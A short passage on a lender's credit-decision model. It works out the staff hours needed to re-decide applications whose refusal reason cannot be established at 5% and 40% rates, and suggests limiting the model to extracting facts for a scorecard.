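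Many unexplained refusals would be reason enough to abandon a model, but a single one is not. Suppose a lender refuses 3,000 applications a year and cannot establish the reason in 5% of them. Officers would have to decide 150 files again, which takes 50 hours at 20 minutes each. At 40%, the work would grow to 1,200 files and 400 hours, on top of the cost of the tests. No law sets a percentage at which a lender must stop using the model, and each of these applicants is entitled to a true reason. Well before 40%, though, the lender would do better to use the model only to extract facts for a scorecard.
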